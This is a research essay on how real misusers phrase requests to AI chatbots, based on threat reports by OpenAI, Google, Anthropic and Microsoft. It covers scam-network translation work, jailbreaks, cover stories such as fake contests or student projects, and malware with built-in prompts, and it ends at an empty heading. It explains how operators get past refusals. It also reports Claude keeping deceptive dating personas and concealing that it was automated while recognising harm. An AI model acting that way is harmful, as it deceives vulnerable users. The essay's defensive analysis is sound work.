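# How real misusers phrase requests to AI models: the evidence of published platform threat reports

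## What threat reports are and what they can show about wording

In a threat report, a company describes misuse of its service that it found and stopped. Security firms have published similar reports on hacking groups for many years. Since 2024, the companies that run the big AI chatbots have also published reports on people who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to write scam messages, debug malware, flood social media with comments or monitor dissidents. A typical entry covers one group and describes who it probably was, what it asked the model for, what the model gave it, and whether any harm followed.

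Threat reports draw on requests that real misusers typed, which almost nobody outside the company running the chatbot can read. Researchers who test whether a model would help a criminal often have to invent the criminal's request, including its wording. The operators (the people or groups behind the banned accounts) wrote real requests and had something to gain from wording them well. But companies publish only fragments of these requests, and only from cases they caught, understood and chose to report.

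### Who publishes them

OpenAI and Microsoft both began reporting on misuse of AI models on February 14, 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed accounts belonging to five groups with ties to governments, two of them Chinese and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives technical detail on the same groups. The groups used the models to look up information, translate technical papers, find coding errors and draft what were probably phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files). Microsoft had not seen any particularly novel attacks result from this use.

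In May 2024, OpenAI turned to reporting on propaganda with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (OpenAI, 2024). In February 2025, Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that OpenAI had been the first AI research lab to publish such reports. By October 2025, the company had counted more than 40 networks of accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

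Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and propagandists, also began publishing reports on AI misuse in January 2025. The first, Google (2025), covers only government-backed groups and their use of the Gemini web app. Later editions cover more. The latest, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, 2026, includes AI tools from other companies, so only part of what Google publishes concerns requests typed into Gemini. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its first report in March 2025 and two more that August and November.

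In 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's report formats diverged. OpenAI published one broad report in February, then narrow ones on two Chinese-linked campaigns in June, a Russian campaign in August, and a Russian and an Iranian operation in October (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by contrast, runs to more than 140 pages. Published on September 10, it covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven subjects are hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to copy its abilities.

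### How a case gets in

A company can report misuse only after something draws its attention. In February 2024, that was a tip to OpenAI from Microsoft, which was tracking more than 300 hacking groups. Microsoft had seen activity on servers and other infrastructure that it already knew belonged to those groups, and OpenAI could then look for the matching accounts.

Companies also run automated checks on their own services, such as safety classifiers. These are programs, separate from the chatbot, that score requests or answers for signs of harm and can block them or flag them for a person to review. Google lists classifiers among its defenses for Gemini, along with protections inside the model and account closures. Sometimes an investigation starts on another company's site. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company's inquiry into the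 Russian campaign of August 2026 began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake research institute.

Investigators then work mostly on connecting accounts to one another and to the outside world. A single message is rarely conclusive, since a request to translate a letter could come from a scammer or an ordinary user, so OpenAI judges patterns of behavior over time. Its investigators use the company's own models to follow leads, and Google's analysts have similar help. The most convincing links tend to come from other sources. OpenAI tied one set of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because they posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such criminals. In a Chinese-language case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages. Neither detail concerns how these people phrased their requests, which matters when assessing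 bias.

The company then bans the accounts and often passes technical traces to other firms or to the authorities. Finally, it publishes only some of the cases. In 2024 OpenAI committed to telling the public about such cases "when warranted." Microsoft called its five profiles a sample, chosen to illustrate the techniques the industry most needed to track. An outsider could not reproduce either company's selection by applying its standard to the same cases.

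### What operators do, and what stands in their way

An operator's simplest option is a plain request, with no false explanation and no attempt to trick the model. A cover story gives the model a false or misleading account of who is asking or why. In May 2026 Google described a hacking group, UNC2814, that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, which made a search for exploitable software flaws look like an inspection.

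Splitting means dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, within one conversation or across several. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report asked for components after the model refused direct requests for malware. Splitting is possible because much of what criminals need is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" that includes requests to translate a text, modify code or build a website.

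In a refusal, the model itself declines a request, rather than a classifier blocking it. Refusals come in degrees. In one campaign described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), operators asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring online opinion that would automatically collect posts by "key persons." ChatGPT gave a general answer of about 500 words on storing and managing data but offered no ideas on how to collect it. Whether that counts as a refusal is a judgment call, and the written accounts contain many such cases.

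Some of the most consequential wording appears outside the conversation, in standing instructions, which set a model's role and rules for many sessions. These include system prompts, memory files and skills. A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the user's first message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that used a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. Such instructions normally sit in a system prompt, and the people who chatted with the bot were the victims. Standing instructions can also guide a coding agent, a program in which a model writes and runs code through many steps with little supervision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can load "skills," which are saved instructions for a type of job. In a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic stopped, the human stepped in mainly to edit the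 skills.

### Three grades of evidence

Direct quotations are the best evidence of how misusers word their requests. OpenAI quoted a worker at a Cambodian scam center who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer." That person used no cover story, at least for the tax question. But quotations in these reports seldom run past a few words, and many operators write in Chinese, Russian or Korean, so the English may be a translation. In June 2026 OpenAI did print the Chinese characters beside "water army," a common term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

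Most of the evidence is paraphrase. For example, OpenAI reports that the operators of the Russian campaign of August 2026 instructed ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. This tells us what they asked for, but not how they worded it. They may have said they wanted a disguise, or they may just have asked for English that sounded native, as many honest people do. Anyone trying to write a realistic test request would need to know which.

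The first two reports show how much a paraphrase can shift the meaning of a request, because OpenAI and Microsoft described the same five groups on the same day. OpenAI wrote that one of them, an Iranian group called Crimson Sandstorm, researched common ways malware could evade detection. Microsoft wrote that the group tried to get help developing code to evade detection and learning how to disable antivirus software. A model might well answer a question about how malware evades detection but refuse to write code that does it. The group may have tried both, but we can't tell from the two summaries.

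The weakest grade of evidence is the company's inference about what the operator meant to do. OpenAI wrote that the malware developer who asked for components "likely assembled" them into something malicious, and added that it could not independently verify anything that happened off its platform. The inference is sensible, but it is about what happened after the conversation, not how the requests were worded.

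The description of a request can also include inferences about its purpose. The phrase "content likely for use in phishing campaigns," from the 2024 reports, might describe a request for a phishing email or for a polite note to a professor. Microsoft's category labels go further, grouping requests under headings such as "LLM-supported social engineering" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots; social engineering is the manipulation of people rather than machines). These headings help defenders compare cases, but no operator is likely to have phrased a request that way.

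### Who is missing, and who takes up too much room

Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Its report gives 37 pages to hacking, 40 to influence operations and four to scams and fraud. These page counts reflect novelty, and most fraud is not new, so they don't show that propagandists outnumber scammers ten to one among Claude's users.

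The same caution applies to any count of tactics. If four out of ten published cases involve a cover story, that proportion describes only the published cases. To get a rate for all misusers, one would also need to know how many operators a company banned without writing them up and how many it never noticed. Nobody, including the companies, knows the second number. OpenAI conceded in its first report that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse.

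The operators whom companies notice are probably more careless than those they miss. The Chinese-linked teams in the June 2026 report uploaded their own work reports to ChatGPT for polishing, including one that explained how to keep fake Facebook accounts from being detected. Anthropic found that an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters had exposed a server's address and several access tokens. Someone who kept the paperwork elsewhere, gave a believable reason for each request and never asked for anything lurid would leave a less detailed record than these operators did, or none at all.

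Two biases skew the evidence on wording in opposite directions. Platforms can more easily catch a request whose purpose is obvious than one that looks like ordinary office work, which would make plain requests look more common than they are and good cover stories rarer. Platforms are also more likely to publish ingenious cases, which would have the reverse effect. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger, and it would be a mistake to assume that they cancel out.

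Cases that began with outside evidence can partly show whether mundane requests are common or just the kind that classifiers catch. Microsoft's 2024 tip was based on infrastructure, so the phrasing of the requests played no part in detection. The requests found were mostly mundane, which suggests that such requests are common among these groups. But there were only five groups, all of which Microsoft was already watching, and their requests went to models from 2023 and early 2024.

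The age and type of model matter because operators adapt to the model and safeguards they encounter. Except for one distillation case, all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos classes. This evidence doesn't show how people would phrase requests to a stronger model with tighter safeguards.

Each company also sees only the use of its own models. OpenAI has repeatedly found operators using several AI models for different stages of the same job. In the August 2026 case, the articles on the fake institute's website did not come from ChatGPT, and many were copied from real scholars. So when a report mentions no request for an obviously necessary step, the operator may have used a competitor's model or done the work by hand.

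Threat reports rarely include full prompts, probably because publishing a request that worked would show others how to repeat the misuse. Privacy is another likely reason. OpenAI marks its own redactions on images of a letter to a scam victim, a staff status report and a forged bar association card, where the hidden parts presumably include names. Without the full prompts, readers can't check a company's summary against the original, and the company has a stake in that summary. When OpenAI writes that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests," it is assessing its own product, and the word "outright" limits the claim to openly malicious requests.

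The companies admit that they can't always verify what misusers claim in their inputs, but this matters less for studying wording than for measuring harm. In February 2026 OpenAI cautioned that its main evidence for the impact of a romance scam was the scammers' own inputs, which suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. The company could not verify either figure, and scam workers drafting a status report for a supervisor have good reason to exaggerate. Even an exaggerated report is good evidence of what scammers paste into a chatbot and how they describe their work when they don't expect an outsider to read it.

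## Scam networks: translation, tone and office work

Scammers use ChatGPT mostly to translate. In the networks from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), most interactions were relatively simple tasks like this. The scams were older than chatbots, and the operators added the model to their existing routines. OpenAI's accounts of the networks below don't mention anyone giving the model a cover story or using a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training.

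Scam networks need translation because of how they are staffed. Many operate from compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs, largely Chinese-led, have workers chat with strangers abroad. Some workers are there by choice, but many were trafficked after answering advertisements for honest jobs. A worker may have to charm a target in one foreign language and take orders in another.

### Two operations from Cambodia

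The most detailed accounts are in OpenAI's February 2026 report. The first operation, which OpenAI named "Date Bait," used a fake dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. Its operators asked ChatGPT for a logo and advertising text for "Klub Romantis," supposedly a high-end dating and escort service. They ran the text as paid social media ads aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Any small business might ask for the same kind of text, and nothing in the request shows that the women advertised don't exist.

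The ads led targets to the chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and then to Telegram, where they received both automated replies and messages from human workers. After some romantic conversation, a "mentor" took over. Workers playing the mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pushed the target to pay for a series of "tasks," such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. The scammers then made a last, larger demand, which they called the "kill." One worker shared with ChatGPT a letter telling a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a made-up data processing error.

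The network used the same accounts for office work. Supervisors wrote in Chinese and staff in Indonesian, so they used ChatGPT to translate. Workers asked for help analyzing accounts, updating the website and connecting their software to OpenAI's models. They also had ChatGPT produce daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of how much they could take from him at the end. The operation tracked performance by department, including a "Lead Generation" team, a "Reception Team" and a "Supervisor Team." Apart from the "kill" values, this resembles the office work of any company that sells by cold call. The worker who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer" belonged to this network.

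The second operation, "False Witness," preyed on people who had already lost money to a scam. Its operators posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover the money. They charged for this in advance, for example through a 15 percent "service fee." Their most common request to ChatGPT was to translate messages to and from targets. They sometimes asked for the reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer, as an immigrant writing to a landlord might also do.

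Some of the accounts also used the models to make fake attorney registration records, a fake New York bar association card and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help. A fake card is harder to pass off as clerical work, but OpenAI's summary does not show whether the operator openly asked for a forgery.

### What scammers ask for at each stage

OpenAI divides scams into a "ping," a "zing" and a "sting." It introduced the terms in *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), which describes a network that offered high pay for trivial work such as liking social media posts. The ping is the first contact with a stranger. The zing is the attempt to stir up a strong emotion. OpenAI first defined that emotion as enthusiasm and later added fear. The sting is the demand for money.

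At the ping stage, operators ask for short promotional writing. The Wrong Number network had ChatGPT write job offers, one of which reached an OpenAI investigator by text message. In OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), the operators asked for comments, often about golf, to post under the social media posts of men over 40, many of whom worked in medicine. The operators of a Nigerian investment scam asked for step-by-step advice on using ads to reach wealthy people in Latin America, and on masking their own location and avoiding platforms' restrictions. They also pointed the model to a platform's public terms of service and asked it to check their ad text for compliance, as a careful advertiser would.

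Tone matters most at the zing stage. The romance-baiting operators sometimes asked for a reply in the voice of a flirty young woman, and supplied her name, education, job, location, hobbies and usually a sideline in online investment. Another Cambodian operation in OpenAI's October 2025 case study had the model invent biographies for investment experts, then pasted in messages from targets and asked it to continue the conversation as the expert. A third operation staged a WhatsApp group chat for a newcomer to read, with half a dozen accounts posing as the expert and investors of varying confidence. The operators had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

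At the sting stage, scammers usually ask for translation again, but the messages now press the target for money. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes a network that worked between Urdu and English and paid recruits imaginary money to write five-star reviews of luxury brands. To withdraw their "earnings," recruits had to pay an "activation fee." In messages that passed through ChatGPT, the scammers urged them to borrow from friends or family if necessary, and became more aggressive if they balked. When someone did pay, the scammers made excuses and asked for more.

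In most of these cases, the operator asks for text in another language or voice, and the instruction hardly changes from the first day to the last. Wrong Number's operators typically alternated between asking for translations of incoming messages into Chinese and of their replies into the target's language, whether the subject was a bonus or a "handling fee." Any evidence of fraud is in the pasted text and accumulates over the conversation, so a model that sees only one early message has very little basis for refusing.

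Operators also don't need a model for everything. The WhatsApp and Telegram messages that greeted Wrong Number's new recruits did not appear to come from ChatGPT. They were generic, routine texts that the network presumably had on file. It used the model mainly when a target had written something that needed an answer, so a researcher who expects scammers to ask for complete scam scripts would miss most of their requests.

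### Where the scam is out in the open

Some requests do reveal the scam, and these tend to involve office work. The network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds. It ran investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation scams, and used ChatGPT for the usual translations and personas. It also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. Users drafted internal announcements, translated discussions of visa overstays and made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and a work permit. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

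In 2025, a scam center in Myanmar had asked for similar help with schedules, desk assignments and dormitory places. Some of its operators also asked about the criminal penalties for running online scams. That question openly concerns scams, but a journalist, a law student or a frightened forced worker could ask it too, and a model would have good reason to answer all of them.

The candid requests are seldom the harmful ones. Some ask for tax advice, which takes no money from victims, while the most harmful messages are submitted for translation. One likely reason for the candor is that a cover story helps a scammer only if someone is checking, and these workers seem to have treated ChatGPT as office equipment. Some office tasks are also hard to request without using the scam's own terms, such as a column of "kill" values.

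The bias toward requests that are easy to catch probably doesn't explain all of this, since several of the investigations began with outside evidence. WhatsApp supplied the lead on Poipet, Meta tipped off OpenAI about the Urdu task scam, and the Wrong Number case began when an investigator received a text message from the network. All three networks were using ChatGPT for translation.

None of OpenAI's descriptions of these networks mentions a refusal. The company may have left some out, and it says its models decline requests that break its rules on fraud. But refusals feature prominently in its descriptions of hacking, so their absence here suggests that scammers seldom encountered them. That would also explain why there is no sign of scammers rewording refused requests in milder terms.

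### Accounts from inside the compounds

People who have worked in scam compounds describe the same habits. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily. At least three-quarters described each of three language tasks: polishing the tone of a draft, translating, and drafting a reply from a pasted chat history. Workers followed a standard copy-and-paste routine. In some places, managers had begun handing out collections of prompts that had worked well, including a request for a Spanish translation in a warm, affectionate tone.

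The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample doesn't depend on what a platform's classifiers can detect, though it is skewed toward people who got out and were willing to talk. The interviews and the platform reports produce the same short list of tasks despite drawing on such different sources, and this agreement is the best evidence available that the list is right.

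Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) carries Reuters interviews that describe the daily work of a scammer. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who says he spent four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thai border, posed to American real estate agents as a rich investor, sometimes a Texas cattle rancher and sometimes an Alabama soybean grower. His bosses supplied a day-by-day script for the week, and ChatGPT helped him sound American. When an agent quizzed him about cryptocurrency or a local housing market, he pasted the question into the chatbot and used the answer. Because his victims wrote those questions, even a complete record of those prompts would contain little of a scammer's own wording. Reuters could not confirm every detail of his account, though an anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue confirmed that he was among the Kenyans freed.

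Some scam workers may not write requests to a model at all. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS with the Associated Press, examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One product, KT Smart Translation, combines four translation services based on large language models with access to 14 social media platforms, so a worker can chat in more than 100 languages from one window. It also included a GPT-4 roleplay chatbot that users could supply with knowledge of a particular industry. Another product offered automatic replies. With tools like these, the developer probably writes the model's instructions, and the worker supplies only the conversation.

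### A dating network run by personas

When a scam is fully automated, the important wording moves into the standing instructions. Date Bait was partly automated, with a receptionist bot and human mentors. The case Anthropic calls GTG-15001 was much more automated. An app studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 individuals. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in that time, or at most about 95 per person.

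The studio advertised the service as fully human. To keep up the appearance, it recruited gig workers and mixed their profiles into the same feed, with about one real person for every three personas. The gig workers did what Claude could not, such as making live video calls and following users back on social media. For their messages, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

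Each user had a limited quota of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins. The deception consisted of a false claim in the marketing and a charge in the app, neither of which appeared in the conversations. Claude received a character description and a message from someone who wanted to talk, just as it would from a legitimate companion app. The crucial difference is that customers of a legitimate app know they are talking to software, and nothing in the exchange showed whether these users knew.

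The system prompt did contain some hints. It told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. These instructions look incriminating only to a reader who knows what the studio had told its customers, because many roleplay apps also want their characters to stay in character. Anthropic judged that the prompt read like an ordinary roleplay or companion product.

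In effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude answered in persona. In a small number of them, Claude's reasoning before its answer identified the harm, including in conversations where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but Claude still replied in persona rather than refusing. Anthropic does not explain why. The standing instructions may have outweighed this reasoning, or Claude may have been too unsure about the setting to refuse.

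Earlier models had also followed such instructions in an experiment by Gressel and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a persona with an instruction not to reveal that it was an AI, then asked each model five questions that an ordinary user might ask a suspicious online friend, 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

The same researchers tested whether content filters could catch what the models let through. They generated 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of contact and trust-building, and ran every message through three filters that companies offer to developers. The filters flagged between 1.6 and 18.8 percent of the conversations, but on inspection every flag was a mistake, triggered by something harmless, such as a teasing compliment. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, had caught 97.6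 percent of a comparable set of tax scams, which are short and full of threats. The romance conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, which made the test hard by design. But insiders said that senior staff take over when it is time to take the victim's money, so a model that handles only the earlier chat may never receive the demand.

### The same messages from the other side

Victims and near-victims also paste scam messages into ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others were using it to run them. The basis for this estimate is thin. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from the week before, put "scam checks" at around 15 million messages a month worldwide and attributed the ratio to Jack Stubbs, one of the company's investigators. The newsletter compared people protecting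 themselves with attempts by scammers, while a recap of an OpenAI event that October compared interactions.

The three-to-one ratio compares people, while the 15 million figure counts messages per month. One scam worker may send hundreds of messages a day and a worried recipient only two, so we can't safely divide 15 million by three and conclude that scammers send five million messages a month. The ratio also depends on OpenAI recognizing scam use, much of which is translation, and any scammers it missed would make the true ratio less favorable. The 15 million figure is more useful because it shows that honest requests containing scam text are very common.

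Those honest requests can contain exactly the same text as the scammers' own. For every scam operation in its October report, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT help people recognize that scam. A man offered $300 a day to write reviews may paste in the message and ask whether it is genuine or, if his English is poor, ask only what it says. The scammer may have asked for a translation of the same message. The man's request is a natural benign twin, a legitimate request worded as closely as possible to a harmful one. A model that refused to translate anything resembling a scam would also refuse to help him understand the offer.

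## Gemini users who posed as competition players, students and experts

Scam workers seldom seem to run into refusals, so they have little reason to lie to a model. Hackers more often ask for things a model won't provide, and Google's reports on Gemini show how some of them responded to refusals. The first report, from January 2025, describes a few who pasted in jailbreaks they had found online. By that November, others were telling Gemini cover stories.

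### Copied jailbreaks and repeated requests

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examined the prompts of government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries. The analysts matched activity on Gemini to technical signals from groups they already tracked. As with Microsoft's 2024 tip, a group could therefore be included even if none of its prompts were worded suspiciously.

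Many of the requests were plain. The Chinese groups sounded to Google like IT administrators trying to save time. One group asked how to sign a Microsoft Outlook plug-in and install it silently on every computer, which real administrators also have to do. Another wanted help with Impacket, a Python tool that works with network protocols and has many legitimate uses. Google judged the purpose malicious because it knew who was asking.

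When Gemini refused, some operators reworded the request or sent it again. In a handful of cases, operators copied a publicly available jailbreak and added their own instruction at the end, such as a basic request for ransomware. Google reported that all these attempts failed.

Google described one group that pasted in public jailbreaks and then asked for coding help. Gemini wrote Python code to convert text from one encoding to another but refused to provide the same code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. The group also used a different public jailbreak to ask for a program that would flood a website with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session. Gemini would probably have written the routine encoding code without a jailbreak, so that code is weak evidence that the jailbreak had any effect.

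Plain requests sometimes got further than jailbreak attempts. A North Korean group asked for code to detect whether a program was running inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts use to study malware safely. Gemini supplied short snippets for simple checks. It also gave a North Korean group several versions of code for recording from a webcam, though the group kept asking, perhaps because it was dissatisfied. These requests were milder than a request for ransomware, so the comparison doesn't prove that jailbreaks backfire. But the examples do show that Google Threat Intelligence Group used "unsuccessful" to describe the attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards, not everything the hackers asked for.

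The one early hint of a cover story came from APT42, an Iranian group that asked for help preparing training material for a red team on how such teams could use AI. Red teams are security staff who attack their own organization's systems with permission. Google took the request as a sign that the group was researching offensive uses of AI, and did not call it a pretext.

### The contest player

In November 2025, Google described a China-linked operator who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system that had already been broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The operator then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, a legal hacking contest in which players break into computers set up for the purpose to find hidden text. This time, Gemini gave information that could help someone exploit the system.

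The operator opened many later prompts about exploiting particular software and email services with a remark about working on a contest problem. In some, they also claimed that a player on another team had said something, which gave them an excuse for asking an oddly specific question. The operator used the pretext in work on phishing, exploitation and web shells, which are programs hidden on a web server that let an intruder run commands. Google said the approach produced advice on the next steps of an attack, but did not say how many prompts used it or how often Gemini still refused.

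A contest story may work where rewording fails because the story changes the apparent facts. A reworded request for help breaking into a computer is still a request for help breaking in. If the computer belongs to a contest, its owner has given permission and nobody gets hurt. But both Gemini and the requests changed between the two reports, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the story alone.

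Google acknowledged that the same prompts would be benign from a real contestant. Organizers often build puzzles around real programs with known flaws, so players do ask how to exploit named software. They also get stuck and ask what to try next, and they hear rumors from other teams. A model has no practical way to check whether someone has entered a contest, and many honest players would not think to mention it.

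The conversation may still contain clues. This operator mentioned the contest only after Gemini had refused to help with a compromised system, which is a good reason to doubt the explanation. But the operator could remove that clue by opening a new conversation with the contest story. Another clue is whether the task fits the story. Exploits and web shells are normal in contests, but phishing fits less well because there is usually nobody to deceive. A target that clearly belonged to a real company would be a stronger clue, but Google did not say whether the prompts contained one.

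Refusing every question that mentions a contest would block many students and hobbyists, and an operator could just choose another story.

It is less certain that cover stories became more common during 2025. In November, Google described operators as adopting them, and it had also seen people pose as cybersecurity researchers. Similar pretexts may have appeared in the January study without being singled out, and APT42's red-team request could have been one.

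### Students with a working server

The Iranian group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros, also known as MuddyWater, had relied on public hacking tools and was now developing its own malware. After Gemini refused some of its requests, the group's operators claimed to be students finishing a university project. At other times they said they were writing a paper or an "international article" on cybersecurity.

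These stories justify different requests. Someone writing an article might need to know how a kind of malware works but would have less need for working code. A final-year project often requires working code, so it is a more useful pretext for a malware developer. Google did not match each story to a request or say which ones got Gemini to comply, so we can't tell whether the operators chose them for this reason.

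The group pasted in a script and asked for help with it. The script listened for encrypted messages, decrypted them and carried out commands to transfer files or control a computer remotely. It also exposed the encryption key and the domain name of the server the group used to control its malware. Google said this helped it disrupt the wider campaign.

A student on a security course might write a similar script. Gemini could have inferred little from the domain name, but Google's analysts could connect it to a real operation, so the case is less useful as a guide to what a model should have detected. The request might have looked plausible throughout. An equally plausible request would have been much harder to trace if it came from a group that had replaced its server's address with a dummy one.

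### Expert personas

Contest players and students can have an innocent reason to ask about hacking, which is that they are learning. Later operators instead presented the work as a professional's routine. In February 2026, Google reported that APT31, a Chinese group, had posed as a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, an open-source package that connects AI models to hacking tools. The group also prompted Gemini with the persona of a cybersecurity expert. It then directed the model to produce testing plans and to analyze test results for specific targets in the United States, including ways to run code remotely on their systems and get past their website firewalls.

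APT31 made a misleading claim about itself when it said it was a researcher, but giving Gemini the role of an expert made no claim about the operator. Honest users often assign such roles in the hope of getting a more technical answer, and APT31 may have wanted the same. In February, Google mentioned the persona as an example of hackers' interest in AI agents, but by May 2026 it was describing such personas as a simple kind of jailbreak. Both descriptions could be right, since the same sentence can make an answer more detailed and a refusal less likely.

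The May report's main example was UNC2814, the group that asked Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and also as a specialist in compiled C and C++ programs. The group was looking for flaws in TP-Link router software and in programs that use a file transfer protocol called OFTP. In a sample prompt that Google published, the operator tells Gemini it is an expert on routers, then says they have extracted a device's files and are auditing them for a flaw that would let someone run code without logging in.

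Most of that prompt may have been true. Anyone searching a router for flaws needs a copy of its software, and the operator probably had one. The word "auditing" is misleading because it implies that the flaws will be reported and fixed. A model that checked each factual statement in the prompt might find nothing wrong. Operators who used Claude went further and claimed that a client had hired them to test its security.

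Google did not say whether Gemini gave APT31 or UNC2814 what they wanted. It gave more detail about UNC795, another Chinese group, which used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create things that broke Google's rules. Google mentioned no cover story in that case. The group kept using Gemini, presumably because it found the ordinary help useful.

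Some operators disguised the task without inventing an identity. In a campaign that Google first saw in December 2025, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok a malicious command and got them to present it as the solution to a common computer problem, such as a full disk. They then shared links to the conversations and used advertisements to bring in victims, who followed the instructions and infected their own machines. The operators supplied the harmful content themselves, as scammers did when they asked models to translate their messages.

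Google now calls APT31 "Tide Castle" and UNC2814 "Dark Castle," so anyone counting cases by name across reports could count the same group twice.

### Prompts written into malware

Some programs send requests to a model while running on a victim's computer or phone. The developer has to write the requests in advance, and nobody is there to invent a new story if the model refuses.

These built-in prompts vary in how much they disguise their purpose. PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that Google found in June 2025, told Gemini to act as an expert in disguising VBScript code and openly asked for help evading antivirus software. Google judged that the program was still in testing and could not yet compromise a device. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine, asked the open model Qwen for commands to collect information about a computer and copy its documents. Its prompts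 gave no reason for the request, although the malware looked like an image generator to the victim.

The prompt in PROMPTSPY, an Android malware program that Google examined in May 2026, was more carefully worded. It gave Gemini a harmless persona and presented the task as a geometry problem of locating buttons and other items on the screen. A separate part of the program supplied the goal. The malware could then follow Gemini's answers to tap and swipe on the victim's phone. An accessibility app for people who can't use a touchscreen might need the same calculations.

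### Does the prompt still matter?

The best-known case in Google's September 2026 report, "From Prompting to Autonomy," is a campaign to steal passwords and other login credentials. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), the attackers used a coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run the campaign in less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the prompt was simple and that the instructions, written in advance, served as playbooks. The agent could scan for weaknesses, fix its own errors and switch internet addresses without human help. It collected thousands of credentials.

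Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes another group, linked to China, that wanted Gemini's help designing a similar system to observe a target, reason about what to do and carry out the early scanning. None of these three accounts mentions a new cover story. In November 2026, Google again reported that hackers were moving beyond basic prompting, this time toward systems of several agents working together.

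The messages an operator types during an attack do seem to matter less than they did, but an agent still works from text, and much of that text is now in standing instructions. An operator can refine a playbook of such instructions over many attempts and reuse it against new targets, so its wording is more valuable than that of any single message. SecurityWeek, ITPro and Mitchell don't say what purpose, if any, the playbooks in the six-hour campaign gave the model for its work. The playbooks may have contained a cover story, or the model may have accepted the steps without one.

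Standing instructions can also influence a model without making false claims. In May 2026, Google reported that hackers were experimenting with a skill for Claude Code built from more than 85,000 real software flaws, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform had collected between 2010 and 2016. The examples steer the model to examine code as an experienced specialist would, which is also one purpose of an expert persona. An honest security team could use the same file.

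Misusers can also get more out of plain requests by automating them. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check code written to exploit them. Google reported no cover story in this case either. A test that sends each request only once would not measure what misusers gain from sending thousands.

### What Google changed

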